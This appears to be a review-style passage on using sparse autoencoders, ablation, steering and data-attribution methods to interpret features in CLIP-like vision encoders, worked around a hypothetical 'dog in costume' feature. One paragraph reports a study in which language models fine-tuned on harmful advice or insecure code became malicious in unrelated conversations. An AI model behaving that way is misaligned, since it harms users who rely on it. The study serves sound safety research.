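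SpLiCE also gives a possible example of captions affecting what an encoder represents. "Doll" was the seventh most common concept for ImageNet's kimono pictures, although all of them showed real people. The paper attributes this to a bias in CLIP's representations or in the captions of its training data. If web pictures of kimonos often show dolls, the directions for "kimono" and "doll" would overlap, and a picture of a person in a kimono would slightly activate "doll". A picture of a live dog in a costume could similarly activate "toy".

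These published examples include animals with young, animals with prey, a relaxed dog, and a penguin that activated a *Doctor Who* feature. None of them shows a feature that responds strongly to clothed animals, such as dogs in costumes, but only weakly to animals or clothes alone.

### The same search in CLIP and DINOv2

If captions produce unusual features, an encoder trained without captions should have fewer of them. Stevens and colleagues used ImageNet pictures to fit SAEs to CLIP and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. One CLIP feature responded to the Brazilian flag, views of Rio de Janeiro and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responded to the Brandenburg Gate, German football shirts and Oktoberfest. The DINOv2 feature closest to the Brazil one also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet pictures that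 activated it most showed lamps.

A third CLIP feature responded to car crashes, plane crashes, cartoons of crashes and damaged metal in general. DINOv2 had features for parts of these scenes, such as crumpled metal in photographs, but Stevens and colleagues found none that responded to both the photographs and the cartoons. They conclude that captions lead CLIP to group pictures that look different but mean the same thing.

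That explanation is plausible. Goh and colleagues had already found neurons for countries and regions in older CLIP models with a different design, so the Brazil feature is unlikely to be a quirk of one SAE. But CLIP and DINOv2 were also trained on different images, and DINOv2's curated dataset may contain fewer flags, festivals and cartoon crashes. The researchers also found their examples by hand, starting from CLIP's features and then searching for the nearest match in DINOv2. A search in the other direction might have found DINOv2 features without an equivalent in CLIP. A concept missing from one SAE's dictionary may also still be present in the encoder.

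Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP and DINO trained on the same images, which removes the difference in data. Their results support the same explanation, though for whole embeddings instead of individual features. A crash feature fits this explanation well, because captions of both photographs and cartoons of crashes would use the word "crash".

DINOv2 has features for some broad categories. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, compared its SAE features with WordNet, the hierarchy from which ImageNet takes its classes. For each feature, they found the smallest WordNet group that included every class it responded to, then calculated what share of the group's ImageNet classes activated it. In one late layer, 90 features that responded to several classes were activated by every ImageNet class in their group.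 These groups included whales, warships and woodwind instruments. Some are small (ImageNet has only two kinds of whale), but the results show that an encoder can learn categories from images alone when their members look alike. Captions probably matter more for concepts like car crashes and Brazil, whose examples look less alike.

### Features that change during training

Most SAEs show an encoder's features only at the end of its training. Qin and colleagues could follow features as they developed because each of the 55,296 numbers in the embedding of their model, Sparse CLIP, acts as a feature from the start. They trained the model on 2.2 billion MetaCLIP pairs and examined it after 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of training. Most of its features responded to both images and text, whereas most features found by earlier SAEs fitted to ordinary CLIP models responded to only one or the other.

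A feature can be named by the words that activate it. Qin and colleagues tested each feature on 98,619 words and compared the results with the pictures that activated it most strongly, out of a random 80,000. For most features the words and pictures agreed closely. The "dog" feature, for example, responded to realistic photographs, abstract logos and printed text.

After only 1% of training, most features already responded to both images and text, but what they responded to could still change. One feature responded first to red fruit and assorted creatures, then to rose hips, and finally to the dog rose, including its hips. Another changed from footballers in general to Lionel Messi. These two fit the theoretical expectation that an encoder first learns distinctions that matter for many image-text pairs and later learns rarer ones. A third changed from goatees to the actor Ryan Gosling and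 then to the footballer David Beckham, while a different feature came to represent Gosling. That change is hard to see as a simple narrowing. Qin and colleagues chose these examples because they were striking, and say they don't know whether such changes reflect new knowledge or noise.

Naming a feature only by its top words can be misleading. One feature initially responded to eye make-up. By the end of training, its top word was "conjunctivitis", but some pictures of eye make-up still activated it, so its response to text had become more specific than its response to images. Similarly, a feature whose top word is "costume" might respond to any brightly coloured fabric.

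Sparse CLIP also partially tests the theory of non-negative training. In the toy dataset, that theory left no dimension for dogs in general, but Sparse CLIP has a general dog feature. Real captions probably break the theory's assumption that images and captions pair up at random within each class. The word "dog" appears in captions for many kinds of dog pictures, so a shared feature is useful.

The sparse model may also be worse at representing several things at once. When Qin and colleagues searched COCO photographs by caption, the right photograph came first 45.5% of the time with an ordinary CLIP, 43.7% with their main sparse model and 41.8% with a sparser one. They suspect that sparse training makes the encoder represent mainly the main subject of a photograph, while COCO's captions often mention several subjects. Such an encoder might represent a dog clearly but the costume it is wearing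 poorly. Features found in Sparse CLIP may therefore not match those in ordinary encoders, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge.

### How the inspection set shapes the features

The pictures used to fit and name features can make an ordinary feature look strange. In the SAE for OpenAI's large CLIP, one feature responded to Italy. Its top pictures included a surprising number of ambulances, which the researcher called a by-product of using ImageNet. ImageNet has an ambulance category but none for Italian streets or food, so many of its Italian scenes are pictures of ambulances. Another top picture showed a dog and had a web address ending in ".it" in its watermark. Someone who saw only these pictures might think the feature represents a concept that the encoder doesn't have.

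This SAE's dog features mixed many breeds, even though ImageNet has 118 dog classes. Their top pictures carried a wider range of labels than those of other features, but that comparison is a little unfair, because a general dog feature can spread over 118 labels while a general ambulance feature has only one available.

The inspection set also determines what the SAE leaves out. When the researcher replaced CLIP's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, CLIP's contrastive loss on ImageNet pictures went down, even though the reconstructions captured only 86% of the variance. This is probably because the SAE kept the directions that distinguish ImageNet's pictures and dropped others that matter for pictures from the wider web. Some of the dropped directions could represent things rare in ImageNet but common in CLIP's training data, perhaps including shop photographs of pet costumes.

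*Line of Sight* (2025) balanced text and images in the data it used to fit SAEs to a chatbot, citing earlier evidence that an SAE's features depend strongly on the dataset used to fit it.

Features learned from ImageNet can still make sense on other pictures. Qin and colleagues measured clarity, the average cosine similarity between the pictures that activate the same feature. For the SAE with 163,840 directions, clarity fell from 0.521 on ImageNet to 0.450 on web pictures from MetaCLIP. The baseline for the whole dataset also fell, from 0.485 to 0.422, so the SAE's advantage shrank only from 0.036 to 0.028. For another SAE fitted only to ImageNet, the advantage grew from 0.034 to 0.087. Clarity can't detect the features that an ImageNet dictionary lacks, which are probably the larger problem.

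The researcher behind the larger SAE later fitted another, with 81,920 directions, to 5 million pictures from LAION-2B, the dataset used to train the encoder. This SAE should cover more of what the encoder learned. But a concept that is common in the SAE's training data is then also common in the encoder's, so a feature for that concept could result from either the encoder's training or the SAE's.

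### Merged and split features

The sparsity penalty can lead an SAE to learn a compound feature even if the encoder represents a costumed dog simply as the sum of a dog direction **a** and a costume direction **b**. If **a** and **b** are perpendicular unit vectors and each has its own SAE feature, reconstructing the sum takes two activations of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. If the dictionary also contains the unit vector halfway between them, a single activation of √2 ≈ 1.41 reconstructs the sum exactly, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ.

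The SAE can even make this compound feature perfectly selective by setting its three features to

$$f_{\text{dog}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big((\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b})\cdot\mathbf{x}\big),\quad f_{\text{costume}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big((\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{a})\cdot\mathbf{x}\big),\quad f_{\text{both}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sqrt2\,(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b})\cdot\mathbf{x}-\sqrt2\big)$$

A bare dog (**x** = **a**) activates only the dog feature, an empty costume activates only the costume feature, and a costumed dog activates only the compound feature. All three reconstructions are exact. Checking pictures further down the ranking would not help in this case, because bare dogs and empty costumes don't activate the compound feature. The dog feature's failure to respond to costumed dogs is known as feature absorption.

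Giving costumed dogs their own direction lowers the SAE's loss by 0.59λ for each one in the inspection set, so the total reduction grows with their number. Whether the SAE does this depends on how many other combinations and concepts compete for the direction. A selective feature for costumed dogs would therefore be good evidence that the encoder represents both dogs and costumes, but not that it has learned anything special about the combination.

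Real SAEs also mix concepts less neatly. In *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, one feature grouped short sleeves with pictures of similar colouring. *Prisma* (2025), which introduced a toolkit for inspecting vision models, reports that SAEs for a small CLIP needed more than 500 active features per patch to reconstruct its activations about as well as language-model SAEs do. With a limit of 64 or 128, some features still had several unrelated meanings. The researchers suggest that a picture may contain more at once than a piece of text does. If so, a strict limit would force the SAE to describe a busy picture with too few features, which would encourage it to merge concepts.

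Larger dictionaries tend to split one feature into several. Using the same language model each time, Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in a dictionary of about 1 million directions, two in a dictionary of 4 million, and eleven in one of 34 million. Similarly, a small dictionary for CLIP might have one feature for dogs, and a larger one might have separate features for dogs in costumes, in snow and on sofas. The number of dog features would then depend partly on the size of the dictionary.

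SAEs can also split a concept across different parts of an image. Standard SAEs treat patches as independent, although neighbouring patches usually show parts of the same thing. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) argue that this breaks concepts into pieces. When they added dependencies between patches to four kinds of SAE, recovery of known concepts from artificial data improved in an average of 96% of comparisons. The change also made features of DINOv2 easier to interpret. A costumed dog covers many patches, some mostly fur and some mostly cloth, so a standard SAE fitted to patches might miss a representation of the costumed dog as a whole.

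### Do frequent concepts get their own features?

Templeton and colleagues tested how a concept's frequency relates to its chance of having a feature in an SAE. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short text naming a concept and recorded the five features that activated most strongly on the last token. They then generated a description of each feature from the texts that activated it, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions was specific to the concept. For the main comparison, they used 100 to 200 concepts from each of four groups: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables.

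Frequent concepts nearly always had a feature, and very rare ones nearly always lacked one. Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own feature was slightly below

$$p_{50}\approx\frac{1}{N_{\text{active}}}$$

where N is the number of features that are ever active. The largest dictionary had about 12 million, so its threshold was a little below one occurrence in 12 million. The three dictionaries followed nearly the same curve once the researchers adjusted for the number of active features.

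This is roughly what we would expect if SAEs assign directions to whatever most often reduces their own loss. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether what mattered was a concept's frequency in the SAE's training data or in Claude's, because the two datasets had a very similar mix of text. They also found that Claude can know about things that have no feature in the SAE. Claude could list every London borough, but only about 60% had a feature in the largest dictionary. Several broader features together may be enough to identify a borough.

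*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), a later study of language models, complicates the pattern. It looked for features specific to particular languages. English made up 74% of the main SAE dataset, and German, French, Spanish and Italian made up the rest, yet these five had fewer dedicated features than other languages. Features that respond to English may often respond to other languages too, so they wouldn't count as specific to English. A language is also much broader than a chemical element, so frequency may predict features better for narrow concepts with clear names.

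The closest equivalent in inspections of CLIP is Goh and colleagues' impression that famous people were more likely to have a neuron if they appeared often in the data. If the rule for language models also applied to images, which is untested, the SAE with 58,000 active features would have about an even chance of having a feature for anything shown in 24 of its 1.4 million pictures. About 165,000 of those pictures show dogs. If one in a thousand of these showed a dog in a costume, that would be 165 pictures, about seven times the 24 needed for an even chance.

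The SAE could then have a costumed-dog feature even if CLIP had trained on very few pictures of costumed dogs, as long as CLIP represented dogs and costumes separately. To show that the feature depends on CLIP's own training data, a researcher would have to compare encoders trained on different numbers of these pictures, using the same inspection pictures for each.

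## Testing what features do and tracing them to training examples

Suppose an SAE fitted to CLIP yields a feature labeled "dogs in costumes", and the label fits even images that activate the feature weakly. CLIP still might not use this feature to match images with captions. Researchers can test this by changing the feature and seeing whether the output changes. The feature also might have little to do with training images of costumed dogs. To investigate this, researchers can estimate how the encoder would differ if it had been trained on other data.

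### Ablation and attribution patching

Ablation is the most direct test of whether an encoder uses a feature. The researcher sets the feature's activation to zero, rebuilds the encoder's activations from the remaining features and runs the rest of the encoder. If the similarity between a picture and its caption falls, the feature contributed to the match.

Ablating thousands of features one at a time takes a lot of computation, so researchers often estimate the effects with attribution patching. Dreyer and colleagues adapted it to CLIP:

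$$R_j = y-y_{-j}\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

Here y is the cosine similarity between a picture's embedding **x** and a text's embedding **t**, y₋ⱼ is the same similarity with feature j set to zero, and aⱼ is that feature's activation. The middle expression is the true effect of ablating the feature. The last expression, activation times gradient, approximates that effect by assuming that the slope at the current activation stays the same down to zero. One backward pass through the encoder gives this estimate for every feature.

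If we ignore a normalisation step inside the encoder and give **t** and the feature's direction **v**ⱼ length one, the estimate becomes

$$R_j\approx\frac{a_j}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert}\left(\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{t}-y\,\frac{\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{x}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert}\right)$$

The first term in the brackets measures how well the feature's direction matches the text. An older method, the logit lens, uses only this term, so it gives a feature the same score for every picture. The second term accounts for the feature's effect on the embedding's overall direction. Cosine similarity depends only on that direction, so a feature unrelated to the text can lower the similarity by pulling the embedding away from the text's direction.

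Suppose the image embedding of the terrier in the pumpkin costume is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for the dog and one for the costume, and the text embedding of "terrier" points in the dog direction. The cosine similarity between image and text is then 0.71. Ablating the costume direction raises it to 1, so the costume's true effect is −0.29, while the estimate is −0.35. Ablating the dog direction instead lowers the similarity to 0, so the dog's true effect is 0.71, but the estimate is only 0.35.

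The estimate fails for a caption that lies exactly along the sum of the two directions. The similarity is then at its maximum, where the slope is zero, so the estimate gives both features a score of zero even though removing either would lower the similarity by 0.29. Real pairs usually have similarities of around 0.3, far from the maximum, but the example is still a good reason to confirm important estimates by ablation.

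Dreyer and colleagues tested several ways of ranking features by estimated effect, using pictures from 100 ImageNet classes. For each picture, they set the ten top-ranked features to zero, one after another. They also started with every feature at zero and restored them in order. Activation times gradient was among the best rankings for removing features and clearly better than the logit lens. Ranking by activation alone worked much less well. In the two largest encoders, some of the most active features contributed nothing to the match between picture and caption, or even reduced it. A picture can therefore strongly activate a costumed-dog feature that doesn't help match it to its caption.

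### Features behind wrong matches

Dreyer and colleagues' SAE for CLIP's last layer has 30,000 components, of which 17,455 were active often enough to study. They used a second, smaller CLIP model to label each of these with the ImageNet-21k class name that best matched the pictures that activated it most. This gave 5,363 distinct labels, compared with fewer than 500 for principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The comparison favours the SAE, because the number of principal components cannot exceed the length of the activation vector, about a thousand. Some SAE components matched no class name well, including ones for clip art, video-game graphics and US states.

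To find components that lead CLIP astray, the researchers first measured how much each component usually contributes to the match between a class name and pictures of that class. They then took pictures of other things that CLIP also matched strongly with the name, and calculated

$$z=\frac{R_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

where μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of the component's contribution on the right pictures. They flagged a component if z exceeded 3, which means that it contributed far more to the wrong match than it normally does to right ones, and then looked at the flagged cases by hand.

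They identified 232 failures of four kinds:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 |
| Words with several meanings, such as "crane" (a bird or a machine) | 76 |
| Misleading visual cues | 57 |
| Text in the picture | 21 |

The researchers searched a fifth of ImageNet's training pictures with one encoder and chose the cases by eye, so these numbers are not failure rates. The compound nouns are the most relevant to rare combinations. "Egyptian cat" presumably matches pictures of other Egyptian things because CLIP's text encoder represents the name partly as the sum of its words. A text encoder with a separate representation for the breed would be less likely to make this mistake. By the same logic, "dog costume" might partly match a picture of a dog without a costume.

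Dreyer and colleagues tested one component by changing the images. They had trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma from the embeddings of a CLIP model for skin photographs, and attribution showed that a component for a red tint counted as evidence against melanoma. When they added red to the images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. They then retrained the classifier with random changes along the component's direction, so that the tint no longer helped to predict the diagnosis. After this, adding red lowered melanoma accuracy by 5 points instead of 21. The attribution had therefore identified a feature that the classifier used, but it did not show why the encoder had a component for red tints.

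### Steering

Ablation shows what a feature contributes to a given picture. Steering shows what it can do when a researcher turns it up. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, set one SAE feature at a time to a very high value in every patch of a picture and recorded how CLIP's match with about 5,000 words changed. They scored each feature by its steerability, which amounts to

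$$S_f=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{I}}\sum_{w}\big(\tilde P_i(w)-P_i(w)\big)^2$$

where Pᵢ(w) and P̃ᵢ(w) are the probabilities of word w for picture i before and after steering. If a feature moves all the probability to one word, the score is close to 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over n words, the score is about 1/n.

The researchers called a feature steerable if its score was above 0.1, which is equivalent to spreading the probability evenly over fewer than ten words. In a sample of 12,000 features from a late layer, 1,322 were steerable, and about 100 of these put all the probability on a single word. A "dragon" feature, for example, made CLIP match almost anything with "dragon". In CLIP's deeper layers, 10–15% of features were typically steerable. The share was similar for ordinary neurons, but an SAE has many more features than the layer has neurons. A quarter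 of the features gave control over about 550 words, compared with about 50 for a quarter of the neurons.

CLIP may still use a feature that scores low. Joseph and colleagues point out that the feature may work only in combination with others, or that the word list may have no term for it. Compound features can therefore score low. If the list contains "dog" and "costume" but no phrase for the two together, a costumed-dog feature might split the probability between them and score about 0.5, as would a feature that merely blends the two directions. The score also doesn't distinguish related words from unrelated ones, so a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally would score the same as one that promotes "dog" and "costume" equally.

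*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) compares what CLIP features appear to mean with what they do in LLaVA, a chatbot built on CLIP. The researchers gave LLaVA a blank white image, turned up one of 65,536 features, asked for a one-word description, and compared the answer with the feature's label.

| | Answer matched the label well | Answer matched poorly |
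|---|---|---|
| Clear meaning | 18.8% | 19.9% |
| Unclear meaning | 25.0% | 36.3% |

About half of the features with a clear meaning therefore had little of the expected effect. The cut-offs were the average scores, and different cut-offs would give different percentages. A blank image is also an odd place to test some features, since a feature that helps distinguish a dog in a costume from a dog without one may do little when there is no dog in the image.

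Kulkarni and colleagues also found that between 27% and 45% of the concepts in two ImageNet-related lists were not the label of any feature, even though they had fitted the SAE to ImageNet. Failing to find a costumed-dog feature in an SAE is therefore only weak evidence that CLIP lacks one.

Suppressing features can also improve an encoder. Joseph and colleagues switched off CLIP features that respond to text, which made the model much harder to fool with words written on objects. In a chatbot built on the sparse version of CLIP, Qin and colleagues found that setting a concept's strongest features to zero effectively removed that concept from the answers. Turning up another concept's features usually made the chatbot name that concept instead, but could also corrupt its output. Switching features off is the safer test because a very high activation puts the encoder in a state that no real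 picture would produce.

### What activates a feature

Before testing what a feature does, researchers need to know what activates it. Its most active patches can be misleading because every patch in a Vision Transformer can draw on information from the whole picture. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a CLIP feature they call "despair", whose activation in one picture peaked on an empty patch of floor. When they traced the activation back through the encoder to the input, they found that spilled pills elsewhere in the picture had caused it. The feature responded only when the pills appeared with a frowning face.

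To test such explanations, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and added patches of the original, beginning with those they had identified as causes of a feature's activation. This restored the activation more effectively than adding the patches where the feature was most active. They also inspected the first 100 features at each layer by hand. Features that were active in one part of an image because of something in another part were rare in the early layers but made up about 14% at layer 22 of 24. Many of these represented abstract or combined concepts, such as "three" or "knight in armour".

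The knight feature is the closest published example to a feature for a dog in a costume, since a knight is also a body in an outfit. But its name comes from looking at pictures and heat maps, which don't show whether the feature would respond as strongly to an empty suit of armour. The same method could help test this. For the pumpkin terrier, a researcher could insert only the patches with the dog's face, then only those with the costume, then both. A feature that needs both would stay inactive until the last step, although an SAE's threshold can produce the same pattern even if the encoder just adds two directions.

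### From influence functions to TRAK

None of these methods shows how training data shaped the model. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses a zebra as an example. A heat map can show that a model relies on the stripes, but not whether it learned them from zebras or from something else with stripes. Data attribution can identify a training image that mattered, but not which part of the image mattered.

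The classic tool for data attribution is the influence function, which estimates how an output f would change if one training example zᵢ counted slightly more:

$$I(z_i)=-\nabla_\theta f^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i)$$

The last factor, the gradient of the example's loss, measures how that loss changes with the model's weights θ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H gives the example's effect on the weights, which is small in directions where the other examples strongly constrain them. The first factor converts this change in the weights into a change in the output.

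This works well for simple models, but large networks have too many weights for an exact calculation, and the approximations are often poor. The most reliable alternative is to train thousands of models on random parts of the data and measure how the outputs vary with the examples included. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, sought a compromise that uses only a small number of models. For each model, they record how the output for every training example depends on the weights, and compress these gradients into a few thousand numbers by random projection. They then treat the network as if it were a logistic regression with the compressed gradients as inputs, because logistic regression has a good formula for the effect of leaving out one example. They average the results over the models.

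A good attribution method should predict how a model's output changes when its training set changes. To test this, Park and colleagues trained image classifiers on 100 random halves of a dataset. They predicted each classifier's output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in its half, then compared the predicted and actual rankings of the outputs. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten categories, the rank correlation was about 0.36 with 100 models. This was far higher than influence functions achieved, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

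For CLIP, they chose an output that measures how well the model connects one picture with its caption:

$$f=\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}+\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Here p₁ is the probability of choosing the right caption for the picture, and p₂ is the probability of choosing the right picture for the caption. The TRAK paper trained small CLIP models on COCO and picked 100 image-caption pairs from outside the training set. For each pair, it removed the 400 training examples with the highest TRAK scores, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained from scratch ten times. The similarity between the target picture and its caption fell by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space lowered it by only 0.11, and removing the examples chosen by TracIn, an older gradient method, had no significant effect.

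This is direct evidence that a small group of training pairs can be responsible for an association in a contrastive encoder, and that these pairs are often not the ones that look most similar. In one example, the target picture showed giraffes but its caption did not name them. The most helpful training captions contained the phrase "a couple of animals", and their pictures did not necessarily show giraffes, while the nearest neighbours all did. For this pair, at least, caption wording mattered more than the species pictured.

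The experiment concerned single associations, and TRAK's scores may not carry over to whole groups of pictures. If a dataset contains a thousand similar pictures of dogs in costumes, leaving out any one of them changes almost nothing, so each score, and even their sum, may be close to zero. Leaving out all thousand could still remove the feature. *GUDA* (2026) found a similar problem in image generators, where TRAK and a variant of it did worse than a simple measure of visual similarity at ranking whole groups of CIFAR-10 training images by influence.

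Influential pairs are not always useful, either. *Captured by Captions* (2025) measured how strongly CLIP models had memorised each COCO pair, removed up to 100 of the most memorised, and retrained. Performance on other tasks rose sharply compared with removing random pairs, whereas in ordinary classifiers removing memorised examples does more harm than removing random ones. Many of the memorised pairs had inaccurate captions. So a strange picture could have a large effect on the encoder because its caption is wrong, and a high influence score wouldn't show whether that was the reason.

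### Influence on and through features

An influence function can use any output that changes smoothly with the weights, including the activation of a feature. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaced f with a language model's activation along a direction **v**, which may come from an SAE or a linear classifier. The score then estimates how much each training example strengthens the feature, instead of how much it affects one particular answer.

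Kowal and colleagues tested concept influence on language models fine-tuned on data in which half the examples were bad, such as harmful medical advice or insecure code. Training on such data can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. They ranked the examples by their influence on an "evil" direction, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained. The resulting models were much less malicious. For one of the two models tested, concept influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

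A simpler method, which ranks examples by how strongly they activate the direction, was often competitive and took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples instead of 1,170. For a costumed-dog feature, this method would mostly list pictures of costumed dogs. That list can't show whether the encoder learned the feature from those pictures or from something less obvious, such as costumed cats or captions about Halloween.

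Concept influence would be harder to apply to CLIP's original training than to fine-tuning, because the calculation keeps the direction **v** fixed and applies to small changes to a finished model. An encoder trained from scratch on different data could represent the same concept along a different direction, since the contrastive loss doesn't favour any particular set of directions.

Another line of work asks which features carry a training example's influence to a prediction. Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026), in *Correcting Influence*, developed the approach for language models, and Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, extended it to chatbots that accept images. Yao and colleagues insert an SAE at one layer and compute the influence of a training example on a chosen prediction. They then divide it among the SAE's features with another activation-times-gradient formula:

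$$A_{itj}=-r_{itj}\,\frac{\partial P_i}{\partial r_{itj}}$$

Here rᵢₜⱼ is the activation of feature j at position t of training example i, and −Pᵢ is the example's estimated influence on the prediction. Each position is a word or an image patch, so the method can indicate, for instance, that a training picture influenced an answer through a "bottle" feature that was active on a certain region of the picture and a certain word of the caption. To make features easier to locate, the researchers trained the SAE to keep each one within a few connected regions and to align image regions with the phrases that describe them.

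They tested the method on small Qwen and Gemma models, fine-tuned to caption photographs, read chest X-rays or answer questions about pictures. In the question-answering task with Gemma, removing the 256 most influential features changed 38.3% of the answers, while removing the 256 most active changed 8.3%. Keeping only the 64 most influential features preserved 75.0% of the answers, compared with 48.3% for the 64 most active.

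These ablation tests confirm that the chosen features affect the answers. The influence of the chosen training examples remains unconfirmed because the researchers did not remove those examples and retrain. Yao and colleagues describe their scores as approximations of the effect of retraining and call for stronger checks against actual retraining.

The method also can't explain where a feature came from. It takes gradients only with respect to the weights above the SAE, so it treats the features as given and estimates how training changed their use. In addition, the training examples came from fine-tuning, long after the image encoder had learned most of what it represents. Concept influence is closer to what is needed to explain a costumed-dog feature, but Kowal and colleagues tested it only on language models.

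### A complete test for a costumed-dog feature

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls for explanations of vision models that people can understand, that can be tested in controlled experiments, and that are precise enough for researchers to intervene. To explain how training data produced a feature, researchers would also have to change that data. A full test of a suspected costumed-dog feature could run as follows.

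The first step is to count the training pairs in which the picture shows a dog in a costume, using an image tagger and checking a sample by hand. The count should separate captions that mention the costume from those that don't, because people don't always name what a picture shows. It should also include dogs without costumes and costumes without dogs, so researchers can calculate the PMI.

Next come controlled pictures. The researchers could photograph the same dogs and cats with and without the same costumes, and measure the activations **x** along the feature's direction **v**:

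$$\Delta=\mathbf{v}\cdot\big(\mathbf{x}_{\text{dog, costume}}-\mathbf{x}_{\text{dog, bare}}-\mathbf{x}_{\text{cat, costume}}+\mathbf{x}_{\text{cat, bare}}\big)$$

If the encoder just adds an animal direction and a costume direction, Δ is zero for any **v**. It's also zero if the encoder has a general feature for clothes on a body. A value clearly above zero means that a costume changes a dog's representation in a way that it doesn't change a cat's. The measurement should use the encoder's activations before any rescaling and before the SAE applies its threshold, since either step could make Δ nonzero even when the encoder only adds the two directions.

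The researchers would then ablate the feature and check whether pictures of costumed dogs match their captions less well, while pictures of bare dogs and costumed cats match theirs as before. As a control, they would ablate a random feature of similar strength. They could also test which part of the caption is involved. In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) split CLIP's similarity score into contributions from pairs of caption words and image patches. They found that CLIP often connects words with the right objects, though its accuracy varies greatly between kinds of object, and that unusual scenes are among its typical failures. If the method linked "costume" to the dog's face as strongly as to the fabric, the encoder might not be separating the two.

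Data attribution comes next, with the feature's activation as the output to trace. It would produce a ranked list of training pairs and a prediction that the final step can check. If captions matter, pairs whose captions name the costume should rank above pairs with similar pictures whose captions don't.

The last step is retraining, with at least four versions of the data:

| Training data | Purpose |
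|---|---|
| Original pairs | Baseline |
| Costumed dogs replaced with bare dogs and costumes without dogs | Tests the combination while keeping both parts equally common |
| Same pictures, but no costume words in the captions of costumed dogs | Tests the captions |
| Same number of random dog pairs removed | Controls for having fewer dogs |

Each version needs several training runs, since encoders differ by chance from run to run. The researchers would fit SAEs to all of them with the same inspection set. They can't look for the original direction in a new encoder, so they would search each SAE for the feature with the largest Δ on half of the controlled pictures, then measure that feature's Δ on the other half. If they used the same pictures for both steps, a search through tens of thousands of features would turn up a large Δ by luck.

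If Δ falls in the second version but not in the fourth, the feature depends on pictures of the combination. If Δ also falls in the third, the captions are part of the cause. If Δ stays the same in every version, the encoder must have learned the feature from something else, perhaps from other dressed animals. The researchers should repeat the measurement at earlier layers, where Kempf and colleagues' doodles stayed separate even without style words in the captions.

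Researchers have carried out versions of all these steps, but on different features and models.

| Step | Closest existing work | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Count the pairs | Udandarao and colleagues counted 4,029 concepts | They compared the counts with accuracy |
| Compare controlled pictures | Dreyer and colleagues changed the red tint of skin photographs | A tint is not a combination |
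| Ablate the feature | Dreyer and colleagues and Joseph and colleagues did this for many CLIP features | They did not test a compound feature |
| Attribute the feature to data | Kowal and colleagues did this for directions in language models | The data came from fine-tuning |
| Retrain without the pairs | Park and colleagues removed pairs that supported a single image-caption match | They measured similarity |
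| Retrain without the words | Kempf and colleagues removed style words from captions | They studied a whole style |

None of these studies followed one feature through every step. Dreyer and colleagues' red-tint study came closest to showing how the encoder uses a feature, because they found the component, estimated its effect and then changed both the pictures and the classifier. Kempf and colleagues' doodle experiment came closest to showing where a feature comes from, because they changed the captions, retrained the encoder and looked at its internal layers. They trained their models mainly on CC-12M, which has about 12 million image-text pairs, so a university group could afford a costumed-dog experiment of the same size, provided the first step finds enough costumed dogs in the data.
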